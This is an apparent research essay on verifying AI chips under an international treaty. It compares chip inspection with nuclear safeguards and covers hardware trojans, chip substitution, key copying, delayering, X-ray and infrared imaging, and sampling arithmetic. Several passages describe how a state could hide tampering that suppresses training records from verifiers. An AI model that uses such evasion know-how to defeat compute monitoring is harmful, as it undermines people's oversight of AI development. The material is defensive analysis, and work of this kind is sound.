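Accountancy is subject to errors, but it has a great advantage over most ways of catching a cheat because inspectors don't need to guess how the cheating was done. Chemical processing neither creates nor destroys plutonium, and operators can calculate the small amount lost to radioactive decay. The rest must still be in the plant or have left it, so a loss produces a deficit in the accounts whether someone carried off a can or tapped a pipe. At Thorp, the accounts gave a warning even though nobody was looking for a leak.

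Plutonium of a given composition is also interchangeable. A bomb-maker has no reason to prefer one kilogram to another, and an inspector can work from the total without knowing which kilogram is missing.

A state that wants to cheat has to hide the deficit. It can keep accurate records and hope the loss passes for measurement error. It can falsify the records, but then a container holds less than declared, and an inspector may measure it. It can also borrow material from another plant during the inspection or fill a container with a less valuable material. All of these methods leave evidence, although inspectors may not find it.

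Because nuclear material is conserved, a host can keep part of its process secret. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out. In 2004 inspectors at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant found much of the equipment behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected proprietary technology. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement on access later that year. The hidden machinery made the inspectors' work harder, but they could still calculate a material balance without understanding how each machine worked.

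Accountancy can't detect a changed circuit, because the change leaves nothing missing. A foundry doesn't draw circuits from a stock that inspectors could audit, and adding a few hundred gates would not alter the number of chips. If an engineer copies the secret key from a chip's root of trust, the original key stays where it was. Inspectors can check that the number of chips delivered matches the number made, but the numbers will match even if every chip contains a trojan.

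Unauthorised circuitry has no obvious equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors can tolerate an error of a few grams of plutonium because a few grams cannot make a bomb, but a few gates in the right place might be enough to make a chip produce false reports.

### Checking what the material is

Nuclear inspectors verify the kind of material as well as its quantity, because a can may have the right weight but contain the wrong material. The IAEA uses instruments that identify material by the radiation it gives off, and takes samples for destructive analysis. Laboratory staff dissolve a sample and measure how much uranium or plutonium it contains and in what mix of isotopes. The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna can measure uranium content from about 40 milligrams.

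Composition matters most at enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235. A plant licensed to make reactor fuel at about 4 percent could secretly make weapon-grade uranium without any uranium going missing. The IAEA therefore accounts for the uranium-235 as well as the total. These accounts would still miss material that was never recorded, such as uranium from an undeclared source. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles that the declared work would not have produced.

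These checks go somewhat beyond counting by establishing what kind of material is present. They work well because a sample from a well-stirred tank has the same composition as the rest of the tank, whereas chips can differ from one another.

Inspectors verify a plant's layout during and after construction by checking it against the floorplans and other design information that the state submits. Baker writes that they use their eyes, simple measuring tools and sometimes equipment that can detect changes to a room or hidden rooms nearby. The rooms and pipes they look for are generally visible.

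### Watching the parts being made

A state could enrich uranium at a secret site that no material balance covers, but it would need centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that do the enriching. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers therefore extended inspections to manufacturing, with the IAEA monitoring two critical centrifuge components for 20 years: rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin, and bellows, the flexible sections that join them.

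Iran had to declare its stock of both parts, the machines that made them, and the locations of those machines. The IAEA could count and number the parts and track them with seals and cameras. It could also monitor the machines continuously to check that Iran used them only to make centrifuges for permitted activities.

Iran stopped implementing these measures in February 2021, and in June 2022 it had the IAEA's cameras removed. The agency later reported that it had lost track of how many rotors, bellows and centrifuges Iran had produced. Renewed access could not replace the missing years of footage.

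The monitoring of Iran's centrifuge components is the closest nuclear precedent to what a chip treaty might need, because inspectors tracked particular components from the machines that made them. They wanted to know how many parts existed, where they went and what the machines were doing. The IAEA had no reason to look for hidden flaws in a rotor tube, because those would have harmed Iran. Hidden flaws in a treaty chip would instead harm the state that relies on it for verification.

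## What it means for a chip to be untampered

Before a Verifier can send inspectors to look for hidden flaws in a treaty chip, it has to decide exactly what they should rule out. Integrity sounds like a single property, but a chip begins as a text, becomes a drawing and then an object, and may spend years in somebody's data centre. People can interfere at every step, and a check at one step may reveal nothing about the others. For this reason it helps to split integrity into five claims:

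1. The design does what its owner says and hides nothing.
2. The layout matches the design.
3. The manufactured chip matches the layout.
4. Nobody has altered the chip since.
5. The chip in use is the one that the inspectors checked.

Baker and colleagues make several of the same distinctions, asking separately whether a manufactured chip matches its claimed layout, whether that layout matches the claimed design, and whether the design is free of backdoors, which are hidden ways around a chip's security.

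### Who could break each claim

Something hidden in a chip's design could come from the designer, from a company that sold the designer a ready-made block of circuitry, or from an employee or hacker who changed the files. In 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalogue of threats to custom chips. It has 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, and one covers the design requirements, which engineers settle before they draw any circuits.

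To support its claim, the owner would have to disclose the design and let outside experts search it for weaknesses. They could also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property. Baker and colleagues call this labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware, and a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state. The experts would also have to decide how to treat ordinary mistakes. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's roots of trust and related security features. Because honest companies make so many errors, a dishonest one can plant a weakness and claim it was a mistake.

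Anyone who can alter the design software can alter the chip's layout without changing the description that the experts reviewed. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide to securing reprogrammable chips, lists modified design software among ten threats. A Verifier may have difficulty checking the layout by running the software again and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues point out that the programs may produce a different layout each time, and that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once. Compromised software may also make the same alteration again. The Verifier could instead reconstruct the circuit from the layout and compare it with the design, as companies already do in patent disputes.

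Either way, the Verifier needs to see the layout, and the designer may not be free to show it. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a study of chip supply chains by a blockchain research organisation, reports that foundries keep the technical files for their processes secret and that their contracts forbid customers to publish layouts based on them. The most advanced process the study found with open files has 130-nanometre features, while the state of the art is about 2 nanometres. A treaty would have to override those contracts or limit the disclosure to inspectors.

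During manufacturing, the mask shop, the foundry or anyone who can break into their computers could tamper with a chip. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer who has edited masks himself, writes in bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that chips remain surprisingly easy to change after the design has gone to the factory. Inspectors could look for such changes by removing a chip's layers one at a time (delayering) and comparing an image of each with the reference layout. They could also watch the manufacturing.

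Many more people could alter a finished chip. Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may handle it during packaging, testing and delivery. Huang adds couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers, and notes that someone could buy a product, tamper with it and return it to the shop in its original box. Under a treaty, though, the main suspect would often be the Prover, which might keep the chip in its own building for years. Evidence that nobody had altered the finished chip would come from seals, cameras, enclosures that show whether they have been opened, and repeated inspections.

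Whoever holds a chip can replace it with another. To rule this out, the Verifier needs a chain of custody, meaning unbroken evidence that the chip now in use is the one that inspectors checked. An identifier that is hard to copy helps. Software is easier to check because users can compute a program's hash, which changes if anything in the file changes, immediately before they run it. Huang (2020) argues in *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem* that no "hardware hash function" exists. According to Huang, experts have to check a chip in a laboratory that is far from the place of use and under different management, and they often destroy the chip in the process. Somebody can tamper with the hardware between the check and its use.

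One actor may be able to break several claims at once. Flashbots gives the example of Intel, which designs and makes the chips behind some of its security features and also runs the service that confirms they are genuine. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a way to measure how much worse a threat becomes when adversaries at different stages cooperate. If a treaty chip comes from the Prover's own country, the Verifier should assume that the designer, the foundry and the data centre can cooperate, rather than treat them as independent and conclude that they are unlikely all to cheat.

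### Five chips that pass at the gate

Imagine five batches of 10,000 treaty chips. Inspectors count each batch at the plant's exit, weigh the chips and compare their serial numbers with a list. A year later they do the same at the data centre. Everything agrees both times, but each batch contains at least one bad chip:

- **Chip A** has a dishonest design. Its designer included a hidden rule that can suppress the saved training fingerprints, and the reviewers missed it. Everyone else did their work correctly, so an inspector who delayered the chip would find a perfect match with the reference layout.
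- **Chip B** has an honest design, but altered software added a few hundred gates to the layout. The foundry printed that layout faithfully. The reviewers could study the design for years and find nothing, because the fault isn't there.
- **Chip C** has an honest design and layout, but the foundry changed a mask. An inspector could find the change by comparing the chip with its layout.
- **Chip D** left the plant in perfect condition, and the Prover altered it later in a repair workshop. Any images from the time of manufacture would still look clean.
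- **Chip E** is a substitute. Inspectors checked the original thoroughly, and everything they found is still true of it, but it is now in a drawer. The chip in the data centre has the same serial number and different circuits.

None of these changes affects the count, and weighing the chips would not reveal them either. A thousand extra gates would add almost nothing to a chip's weight, because the factory forms transistors in silicon that is already there. Even with a generous allowance of one extra cubic micrometre of copper wiring per gate, the total would be about nine billionths of a gram.

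A serial number doesn't prove that a chip is untampered, because whoever makes or replaces the chip can mark it with any number. According to Brookings' *Compromised By Design?*, counterfeiters have taken used parts out of discarded equipment, relabelled them and sold them as new. Careful buyers therefore check that a chip has the right dimensions and that nobody has added the markings later. But the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) found that buyers rarely have the equipment to detect malicious circuits.

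Premise 2 says that treaty chips need assurance about each unit's internal logic, and the five chips also show what "each" means there. The faults in A and B would be present in all 10,000 chips of their batches, so a single successful review of the design and layout would protect them all. The foundry could have put the fault in C into one chip or all of them, depending on when it used the altered mask. Inspecting D or E would reveal nothing about other chips. So the Verifier needs evidence about individual chips mainly for what happens during and after manufacture.

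### What an identifier proves

Identifiers are still needed to show which chip a test result applies to. A printed number is the weakest kind. A better one is a secret key inside the chip, used to sign messages. The maker registers a matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a registered key. A chip can also be identified by a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a number from the tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves in every chip. Flashbots explains that no factory is precise enough to make two alike, and that an attempt to read the circuit's fine structure should destroy it.

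Even if such an identifier works perfectly, the Verifier learns only which chip it has, not whether the circuits have been tampered with. If the foundry put a trojan into chip number 4,711 before anyone registered it, the identifier will keep correctly identifying the compromised chip as number 4,711.

A chip with a root of trust can also sign a statement about the firmware it is running, but the root of trust that produces the statement may itself have been tampered with. As bunniestudios points out, malicious hardware could forge a hash so that bad code looked good. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that a chip might contain a root of trust with an open, well-reviewed design that is only a decoy, without a working connection to the rest of the chip. Inspectors could then confirm every gate in the root of trust and still be wrong about how the chip behaved.

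A chip's identifier may not even prove which chip it is. In a common practice called key injection, the maker generates the secret key outside the chip and then writes it in, so the maker can keep a copy and impersonate the chip. Inspectors have some hope of finding a trojan because it has to exist physically, but a copied key need not leave any trace. The chip could match its layout perfectly and never have been altered or replaced. The best place to catch this problem is the design review, where experts can reject any chip whose key an outsider could handle.

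Flashbots prefers that a chip generate its own key from electrical noise, either when someone verifies it or when it reaches its operator. Under a treaty the operator would often be the Prover, so the Verifier would want to be present when the key is generated.

### What a working chip proves

Factories test every chip by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs. This works very well for the faults it is meant to find. A broken wire or a missing transistor usually causes wrong outputs for a large share of inputs, so even a short test is likely to reveal it.

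A trojan's designer can choose the share of inputs that reveal it. Suppose a chip misbehaves only when it receives one particular 128-bit number, which is a string of 128 ones and zeros. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If an inspector tries strings at random, each test has one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being the right one, and on average it takes that many tests to succeed. The time this would take depends enormously on the length of the number:

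| Length of the secret number | Possible values | Average search at a billion random tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

The last search would take roughly 780 billion times the age of the universe, which is about 13.8 billion years. If the inspector had started at the beginning of the universe, the chance of having found the number by now would be about one in 780 billion. With a million testing machines running in parallel, the chance would be about one in 780,000.

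If a chip correctly handles a billion random inputs, an inspector can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than three in a billion. This is excellent evidence against accidental faults, which aren't designed to escape testing, but very weak evidence against deliberate tampering, because a saboteur needs only one input and can hide it among 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Some accidental defects also go undetected. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, note that security processors have reached the market with defective random number generators, which are among the most important parts of such chips. Researchers have also deliberately designed harmful changes too small for routine tests to detect. Mavroudis and colleagues conclude that attackers seem to be winning against those who try to detect them. They have some interest in this conclusion, since they propose a system that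 tolerates bad chips instead of finding them.

Inspectors who know a chip's design can search for inputs that activate its rarely used parts. *COVERT* (2026), a paper on finding trojans in off-the-shelf processors, describes such methods. They work much better than random guessing, but they search only the design the inspectors were given, which would not include the extra gates in chips B and C.

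The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, gave much the same warning in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005). It said that nobody could add trust to a chip after fabrication, and that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect unwanted changes. A briefing in the report's appendix, from the industry consortium SEMATECH, suggested that exhaustive signal testing probably belonged to a class of problems that quickly become too large for computers to solve. The arithmetic for functional tests has not changed since, but Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about reverse engineering, because the semiconductor industry has established methods for imaging chips and reconstructing their circuits.

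### When the designer is also a suspect

Inspectors can't check a chip by closing a material balance, as they can at a plutonium plant. The nearest equivalent might be a measurement of the whole chip, such as its power draw. But a trojan of 1,000 gates has roughly 4,000 transistors, one ten-millionth of a chip with 40 billion. If the chip draws 700 watts, shared equally among its transistors, the trojan accounts for 70 millionths of a watt, and probably less while idle. Ordinary differences between chips of the same model would hide it. Inspectors could improve their chances by measuring one small area at a time, but they would still need to know what a normal reading looked like.

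A chip is usually judged untampered by comparing it with a "golden" chip known to be good. According to *COVERT*, existing detection methods assume at least one of a trojan-free reference, full access to the design, or the freedom to modify the design to make it easier to check. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that interpreting chip images also becomes subjective and error-prone without a trusted baseline.

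If only the foundry is suspected of tampering, the designer can supply a reference to check the chips against, because it knows what it ordered. Baker and colleagues observe that hardware security research often assumes a trusted designer. That assumption fails when a rival state's company designed the chip. Inspectors could still compare the chips with each other and pick out the odd ones, but Flashbots raises the possibility that they all have the same trojan, in which case the comparison would find no differences.

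Baker and colleagues list other problems that a suspect designer causes, and suggest a remedy for each. The designer may overstate or understate the chip's performance, which would mislead anyone calculating how much computing the Prover has done. Inspectors could instead estimate performance by comparing the chip with known ones. The designer also normally has the authority to approve firmware updates, but the parties could revoke its keys. Finally, it supplies the reference values that others use to check the firmware. The Prover and the Verifier could produce these values together by simulating a correct start-up on equipment that both accept. These ideas seem reasonable, though the last one assumes that the two sides already have some equipment they both trust.

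*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) proposes a way to detect Trojans from a chip's electromagnetic emissions without a golden chip or any details of the design. This could be very useful to a Verifier. But any such method has to treat some patterns as suspicious, and a designer who knows which ones may be able to avoid them. A treaty would make them easier to avoid, since the Prover would probably have to agree to the inspection method in advance.

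The two sides could also design the chip together, so that neither has to trust a design it had no part in. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this for devices that would check how AI chips are used. It suggests that a new joint design may be especially necessary for the secure enclosure around the device, because the enclosure's security is harder to prove mathematically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared data centre, where both sides would need to trust every company that had contributed to the AI chips, and says it is unclear what would be enough to convince them. Open-source processors offer some precedent, but they are far slower than leading AI chips, and the design work might take years.

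Rival blocs that cannot agree on one design could each supply their own device, and the Verifier would accept a result only if both devices produced it. A trojan in one device would then cause a disagreement instead of a false report. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees notes that the component comparing the two results would still need protection from an enclosure both sides trust. The parties would still have to certify that part together, but they would have far less hardware to certify.

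## How well one chip can be checked

Whether two states certify a whole AI chip or only a small part of it, their inspectors need a way to tell whether a finished chip matches the reference layout. The most thorough method known is to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each one.

### Taking a chip apart

A chip has its transistors at the bottom, in the silicon, with many layers of metal wiring above them, joined by short vertical connectors called vias. Engineers build most of the logic from standard cells, which are ready-made groups of a few transistors that each do one simple operation. They fill the gaps with filler cells that do nothing. Only an electron microscope can show features this small quickly enough to be practical, and electrons barely penetrate the surface, so inspectors have to remove everything above a layer to see it.

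1. A technician removes the package with acid or a milling machine, leaving the bare chip.
2. The technician strips away one layer by polishing, chemical etching or a beam of ions, and stops when the next layer shows.
3. An electron microscope scans the surface and takes thousands of small images, which software stitches into one picture. The technician then repeats the second step until no layers remain.
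4. Software aligns each picture with the reference layout, correcting for rotation, stretching and mistakes in the stitching.
5. Software compares the two and flags every place where they differ.
6. A person looks at each flagged place and decides whether it shows a real change or a speck of dust.

Stripping a layer evenly is hard because some structures wear away faster than others, so one corner of a picture may still show the layer above.

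Automatic comparison is also difficult, because the layout is a clean drawing and the microscope produces a noisy grey image. Software first has to work out which grey patches are wires, vias or parts of transistors. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) reports that this remains a challenge, although machine learning does better than older methods. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) trained such software on images of a small microprocessor, and it detected modified shapes with just over 91 percent accuracy. The images covered a square 156 micrometres on a side, about 0.2 percent of the chip, and the researchers still had to deal with debris from the etching. A Verifier would need far better accuracy for a chip with billions of shapes.

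### Thirty-seven changes out of forty

The best evidence of how often such a comparison succeeds comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues split into one team that made changes and another that looked for them. They used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctoral research, one from each of the manufacturing generations labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer processes, which fit more transistors into the same area.

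The red team could not add a trojan to an existing chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos instead altered the design files after the chips were made, so that unmodified chips no longer matched their layouts. For each chip he made ten changes at random positions. In four places, the chip had a logic cell where the altered layout showed filler, as if a foundry had added the cell. In the other six, the chip and the layout had different logic cells. There were 40 changes in total among 3.4 million cells, and the blue team did not know where they were.

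The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are. Its software then cut out the image of every cell. If the drawing showed filler, the software checked for vias, which only working cells should have. If the drawing showed a logic cell, the software compared the image with that of another cell of the same type on the same chip.

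| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

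The software took another two to five hours per chip. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, or one for every 6,600 cells, some of them caused by dust and debris. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck could hide a whole row of cells. A person could probably look through 360 flagged images in a day. Puschner said the results gave cause for "cautious optimism", and the team expected to improve them with a clean room, a better microscope and machine learning.

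These samples are too small to give a reliable miss rate. The team missed three of six replaced cells at 28 nanometres, so the true miss rate for such changes could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. It found all 16 added cells, but even that result is consistent with a miss rate as high as 17 percent.

A working trojan would probably need several changed cells, and inspectors have to notice only one. If each change independently had an even chance of escaping notice, a trojan with ten changes would go undetected in about one in a thousand inspections. However, the red team placed its changes at random, while a saboteur would choose the ones that are hardest to see, and these might all escape together. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and concluded that some changes to a chip's logic may not show up in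 images of this kind.

The 2023 test also covered only the lowest layer. It would have missed a rerouted wire above that layer if every cell was still in place. A full check has to repeat the work for the wiring layers, and the test doesn't show how many changes inspectors would find there.

### Newer and larger chips

The 28-nanometre process was more than a decade old in 2023, and leading AI chips are several generations newer. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research on reverse-engineering chips, found 40 publications on taking chips apart that named the manufacturing process and 39 that did not. Of the 40, only four dealt with processes of 22 nanometres or below, and none dealt with the newest type of transistor, which manufacturers introduced around 2022.

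According to the review, newer chips are harder to read partly because their thin, closely spaced wires blur together in the images, and partly because software trained on one process or layer often does badly on another. Industrial engineers have delayered and imaged 10-nanometre chips, so these physical steps can work on newer chips than the academic record suggests. But nobody seems to have published a blind test on a process newer than 28 nanometres that counted both misses and false alarms. An intelligence agency may have run one and kept the results secret.

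Large chips also take a long time to image. A large AI chip has an area of about 800 square millimetres, more than 800 times the area that the blue team imaged at 28 nanometres. At the blue team's pace, photographing a single layer would take about three and a half years. ZEISS, a German manufacturer, sells a much faster microscope that scans with 91 electron beams at once. ZEISS says it images a square centimetre in about three hours, with each pixel 3.5 nanometres wide. At that speed, one layer of the AI chip would take a day and produce about 70 terabytes of images, not counting the time needed to strip the layers.

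At the false-alarm rate seen on the 28-nanometre chip, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms, and faster microscopes would not reduce that number. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need roughly two years of full-time work.

### From the layout to the design

Even if inspectors find that a chip matches its layout exactly, the layout might not implement the reviewed design, as happened with Chip B. To rule that out, they have to determine whether the scanned layout matches a description of the circuit in a hardware description language, which Baker and colleagues left as an open research problem.

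The usual approach is circuit extraction. Software recognises the transistors and cells in the layout, follows the wires between them, and writes out a netlist, which is a list of the logic gates and their connections. Inspectors can then compare the netlist with the reviewed design.

In a netlist extracted from microscope images, one false gap in a wire disconnects two gates, and one false bridge joins two signals that should be separate. According to *SAMSEM* (2026), extraction tolerates very few such errors. Researchers often have to mark up part of every layer of every chip by hand and train software on the result. *SAMSEM* tries to reduce that work by adapting a general image-recognition model to pictures of 14 different chips. According to *SoK*, some errors may be easier to correct in the netlist than in the images, because software can look for connections that make no sense.

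Inspectors could avoid much of this difficulty by extracting the netlist from the layout file, which has no dust or noise and which they need anyway as a reference. They would then need the images only to check that the chip matches the file.

Chip designers already run a comparison like this on their own layouts, but they trust the software that does it and the foundry's description of what each cell does. Under a treaty, suspects might supply both. The software that produces the gates also rearranges the logic heavily, so inspectors can't check the two versions by reading them side by side and need a proof that the versions always give the same outputs.

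Baker and colleagues add that the layout must have no analog additions, which are circuits that use continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros and that a list of logic gates could leave out. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that delayering a limited area might reveal such trojans.

They also explain that the problem has remained open because anyone who trusts the designer has no need to solve it. In early 2025 they found little or no work under way on most of the research challenges they listed. This suggests that the problem is hard partly because it has been neglected, so a determined government programme might make fairly quick progress.

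### Looking without opening

A check that left the chip intact would be far more useful than delayering, because the Prover could keep using the chip. There are three main candidates for such a check.

X-rays pass through a chip, so a computer can combine views from many angles into a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital scan. The sharpest images need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how a Swiss team moved a piece of a chip through the beam in tiny steps and computed an image from the scattered rays. Laboratory machines are smaller and less precise. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a result from one.

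Infrared light also passes through silicon, at wavelengths a little above 1,000 nanometres. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, shone infrared lamps on the backs of chips and photographed the lowest layer of wiring using digital cameras without infrared filters. This works even on a chip already soldered to a circuit board.

Inspectors compare a chip's fingerprint, a record of its power draw or electromagnetic emissions during a set task, with that of a golden chip. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015), in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, write that such comparisons typically miss any trojan smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design.

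| Method | Finest detail | Demonstrated on | Speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron X-rays | 4 nm | A piece less than 5 micrometres across | About 19 minutes per cubic micrometre | Changes in doping |
| Laboratory X-rays | 160 nm | 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip | Just over 10 hours for that volume | Gates and fine wires of modern chips |
| Infrared | 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres per pixel | Chips 3.9 and 8 mm wide | Several seconds per exposure | Single gates and changes in doping |
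| Power or electromagnetic fingerprint | No image | Whole chips | As long as the chip takes to run the task | Trojans below about 1/10,000 of the design |

The Swiss images are sharp enough for a modern chip, but the team had to cut out a piece, which damages the chip. In earlier work the institute imaged a 16-nanometre chip without cutting out a sample, at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Speed is the greater obstacle. The record-setting instrument captures about 14,000 points a second, each a cube 4 nanometres wide. At that rate, imaging a block one millimetre square and ten micrometres deep would take about 350 years. The laboratory machine would need nearly ten years for the same block, or under two if its developers are right that shorter exposures would have been enough. Its images would also be too coarse for a modern chip.

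Few synchrotrons exist, so a chip would also have to travel to one and back, which leaves the gap between check and use that Huang warns about. With Huang's own method, an inspector could photograph a chip where it sits in a data centre, count its memory blocks and other large parts, and notice if somebody had substituted a chip with a different design. But even at the method's sharpest, each pixel would cover about 130 transistors on a chip with 100 million per square millimetre, so a few extra gates would change only the shade of a pixel or two. The method also requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed.

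Huang proposes to close part of this gap with a self-test in which the chip computes a checksum that mixes in some of its ordinary working state. To fake the right answer, a trojan would have to track that state too, which takes extra circuitry. The designer could include enough state that any such trojan would be large enough for infrared light to reveal. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits would be enough on a 28-nanometre chip and that newer processes would need more. Combining these two weak checks is promising, but it relies on a good self-test, and under a treaty the designer who would have to build it may be a suspect.

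Fingerprints are least effective against small trojans. By the 2015 figures, the smallest detectable trojan on a chip with 40 billion transistors would have at least 4 million transistors. The 1,000-gate trojan considered earlier has about 4,000, so it is at least a thousand times too small. If inspectors could isolate the signal from a block of 40 million transistors, the same trojan would be at the limit of detection. Researchers may have improved on these figures since 2015, but the improvement would have to be very large for a whole-chip measurement to be useful.

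Changes in doping are hard to detect with nearly every method. Doping means adding traces of other elements to silicon to control how a transistor behaves, so altering it can change a circuit without moving any of its shapes. Huang considers such changes invisible to infrared light, synchrotron X-rays and ordinary electron microscopy. Dubrova and colleagues write that inspectors could in theory find them by also photographing the layer of contacts just above the transistors, but that good images of that layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

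### Many copies at once

None of the checks that leave a chip intact can replace delayering, so Baker and colleagues look for ways to speed it up. They cite a figure of up to 100 layers for a modern chip. At a day per layer, one fast microscope would need more than three months to image an AI chip, and by then a cheater might have finished training a prohibited model.

They propose dividing the work in three ways. Inspectors could take 100 copies of the chip, strip each one down to a different layer, and photograph all the layers at once. They could also photograph the same layer on several copies at once, since they need more than one image to remove noise. And they could divide the imaging of each layer by using more electron beams or slicing the chip into pieces. Baker and colleagues note that some mask-writing machines already use 260,000 beams, although those machines draw patterns and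 do not photograph them.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. Finishing the 100 layers in a day would take 100 microscopes at more than a million dollars each. The imaging would also destroy 100 chips, or 500 if the inspectors wanted five images of each layer. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 500 chips would cost $15 million, much less than the microscopes. Using ten microscopes would be cheaper but take ten days, and the inspectors could use them again for the next batch.

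Spreading the layers over many copies gives the inspectors a complete set of images, but each layer comes from a different chip, so they never examine any one chip completely. The method speeds up the search for faults that every copy shares, and the images should show any such fault. If someone altered only one of the 100 chips, the inspectors would see the change only if they had stripped that chip down to an affected layer. How much they can infer about unopened chips depends on how they chose their sample.

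To reduce the work, inspectors could scan only certain components, such as the module that contains the root of trust, as Baker and colleagues also suggest. If that module covered one square millimetre, the fast microscope could photograph one layer in about two minutes and 100 layers in about three hours. If the module had 500,000 cells, the scan would produce about 120 false alarms at the 28-nanometre rate, which a reviewer could check in a morning. The inspectors would also have to trace the wires leading out of the module to rule out a decoy. This would be easiest if the module were a separate chip made on an older process.

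## Whether testing a sample can vouch for the rest

Delayering destroys a chip, so inspectors have to judge the chips that go into use by the ones they delayered. A match factory has the same problem. The only sure way to find out whether a match lights is to strike it, so the factory strikes a few from each lot and sells the rest.

Testing a sample works for matches because the faults are accidental and customers can put up with a few duds. With treaty chips, a saboteur decides how many to alter and which ones, and for some purposes a single bad chip may be too many.

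### Containers of uranium

Nuclear inspectors face part of this problem at fuel plants, which may hold thousands of containers. They measure a random selection. A technical manual that the IAEA (1982) wrote for its safeguards work sets the size of the selection with a formula:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

- N is the number of items in the group.
- d is the number of defective items that the inspectors must be able to detect.
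- β is the chance they accept of missing all d of them.
- n is the number of items they have to test, rounded up.

The inspectors count even one defective item as a detection. If they test n of the N items, each defective item has a 1 − n/N chance of escaping the sample, and the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. It slightly overstates the number of tests needed, because inspectors don't draw the same item twice. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that an exact calculation saves at most three tests in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards.

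In one of the manual's examples, a plant holds 12,000 containers, each with 20 kg of uranium, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. A thief would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, so d is 75. With β at 5 percent, the inspectors need to test 470 containers, about 4 percent of the total.

The thief could take only a fifth of the uranium from each container, which a crude instrument might miss. But the thief would then have to open 375 containers, and inspectors with a better instrument would need to test only 96 to have the same chance of finding one of them. A thief therefore has to choose between taking a lot from a few containers and a little from many. A chip saboteur doesn't face this tradeoff, because making a trojan smaller and harder to see doesn't require putting it in more chips.

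### The same formula for 100,000 chips

Suppose a plant makes 100,000 AI chips, inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of missing the bad ones, and their test never makes a mistake. The table uses the earlier assumption of $30,000 per chip.

| Bad chips among 100,000 | Chips to test | Value of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | $0.9 million |
| 1,000 | 300 | $9 million |
| 100 | 2,952 | $89 million |
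| 10 | 25,887 | $777 million |
| 1 | 95,000 | $2.85 billion |

To be 95 percent sure of finding a single bad chip, the inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 chips, leaving the customer with 5,000. Even for a 50 percent chance of finding it, they would have to destroy half the chips.

The size of the production run makes little difference if the saboteur alters a fixed share of it. When 1 percent of the chips are bad, about 300 tests are very likely to find at least one, whether the run is 100,000 chips or 10 million. If the saboteur needs only a fixed number of bad chips, a larger run makes them harder to find. With 1,000 bad chips among 10 million, the same chance of finding one would take almost 30,000 tests.

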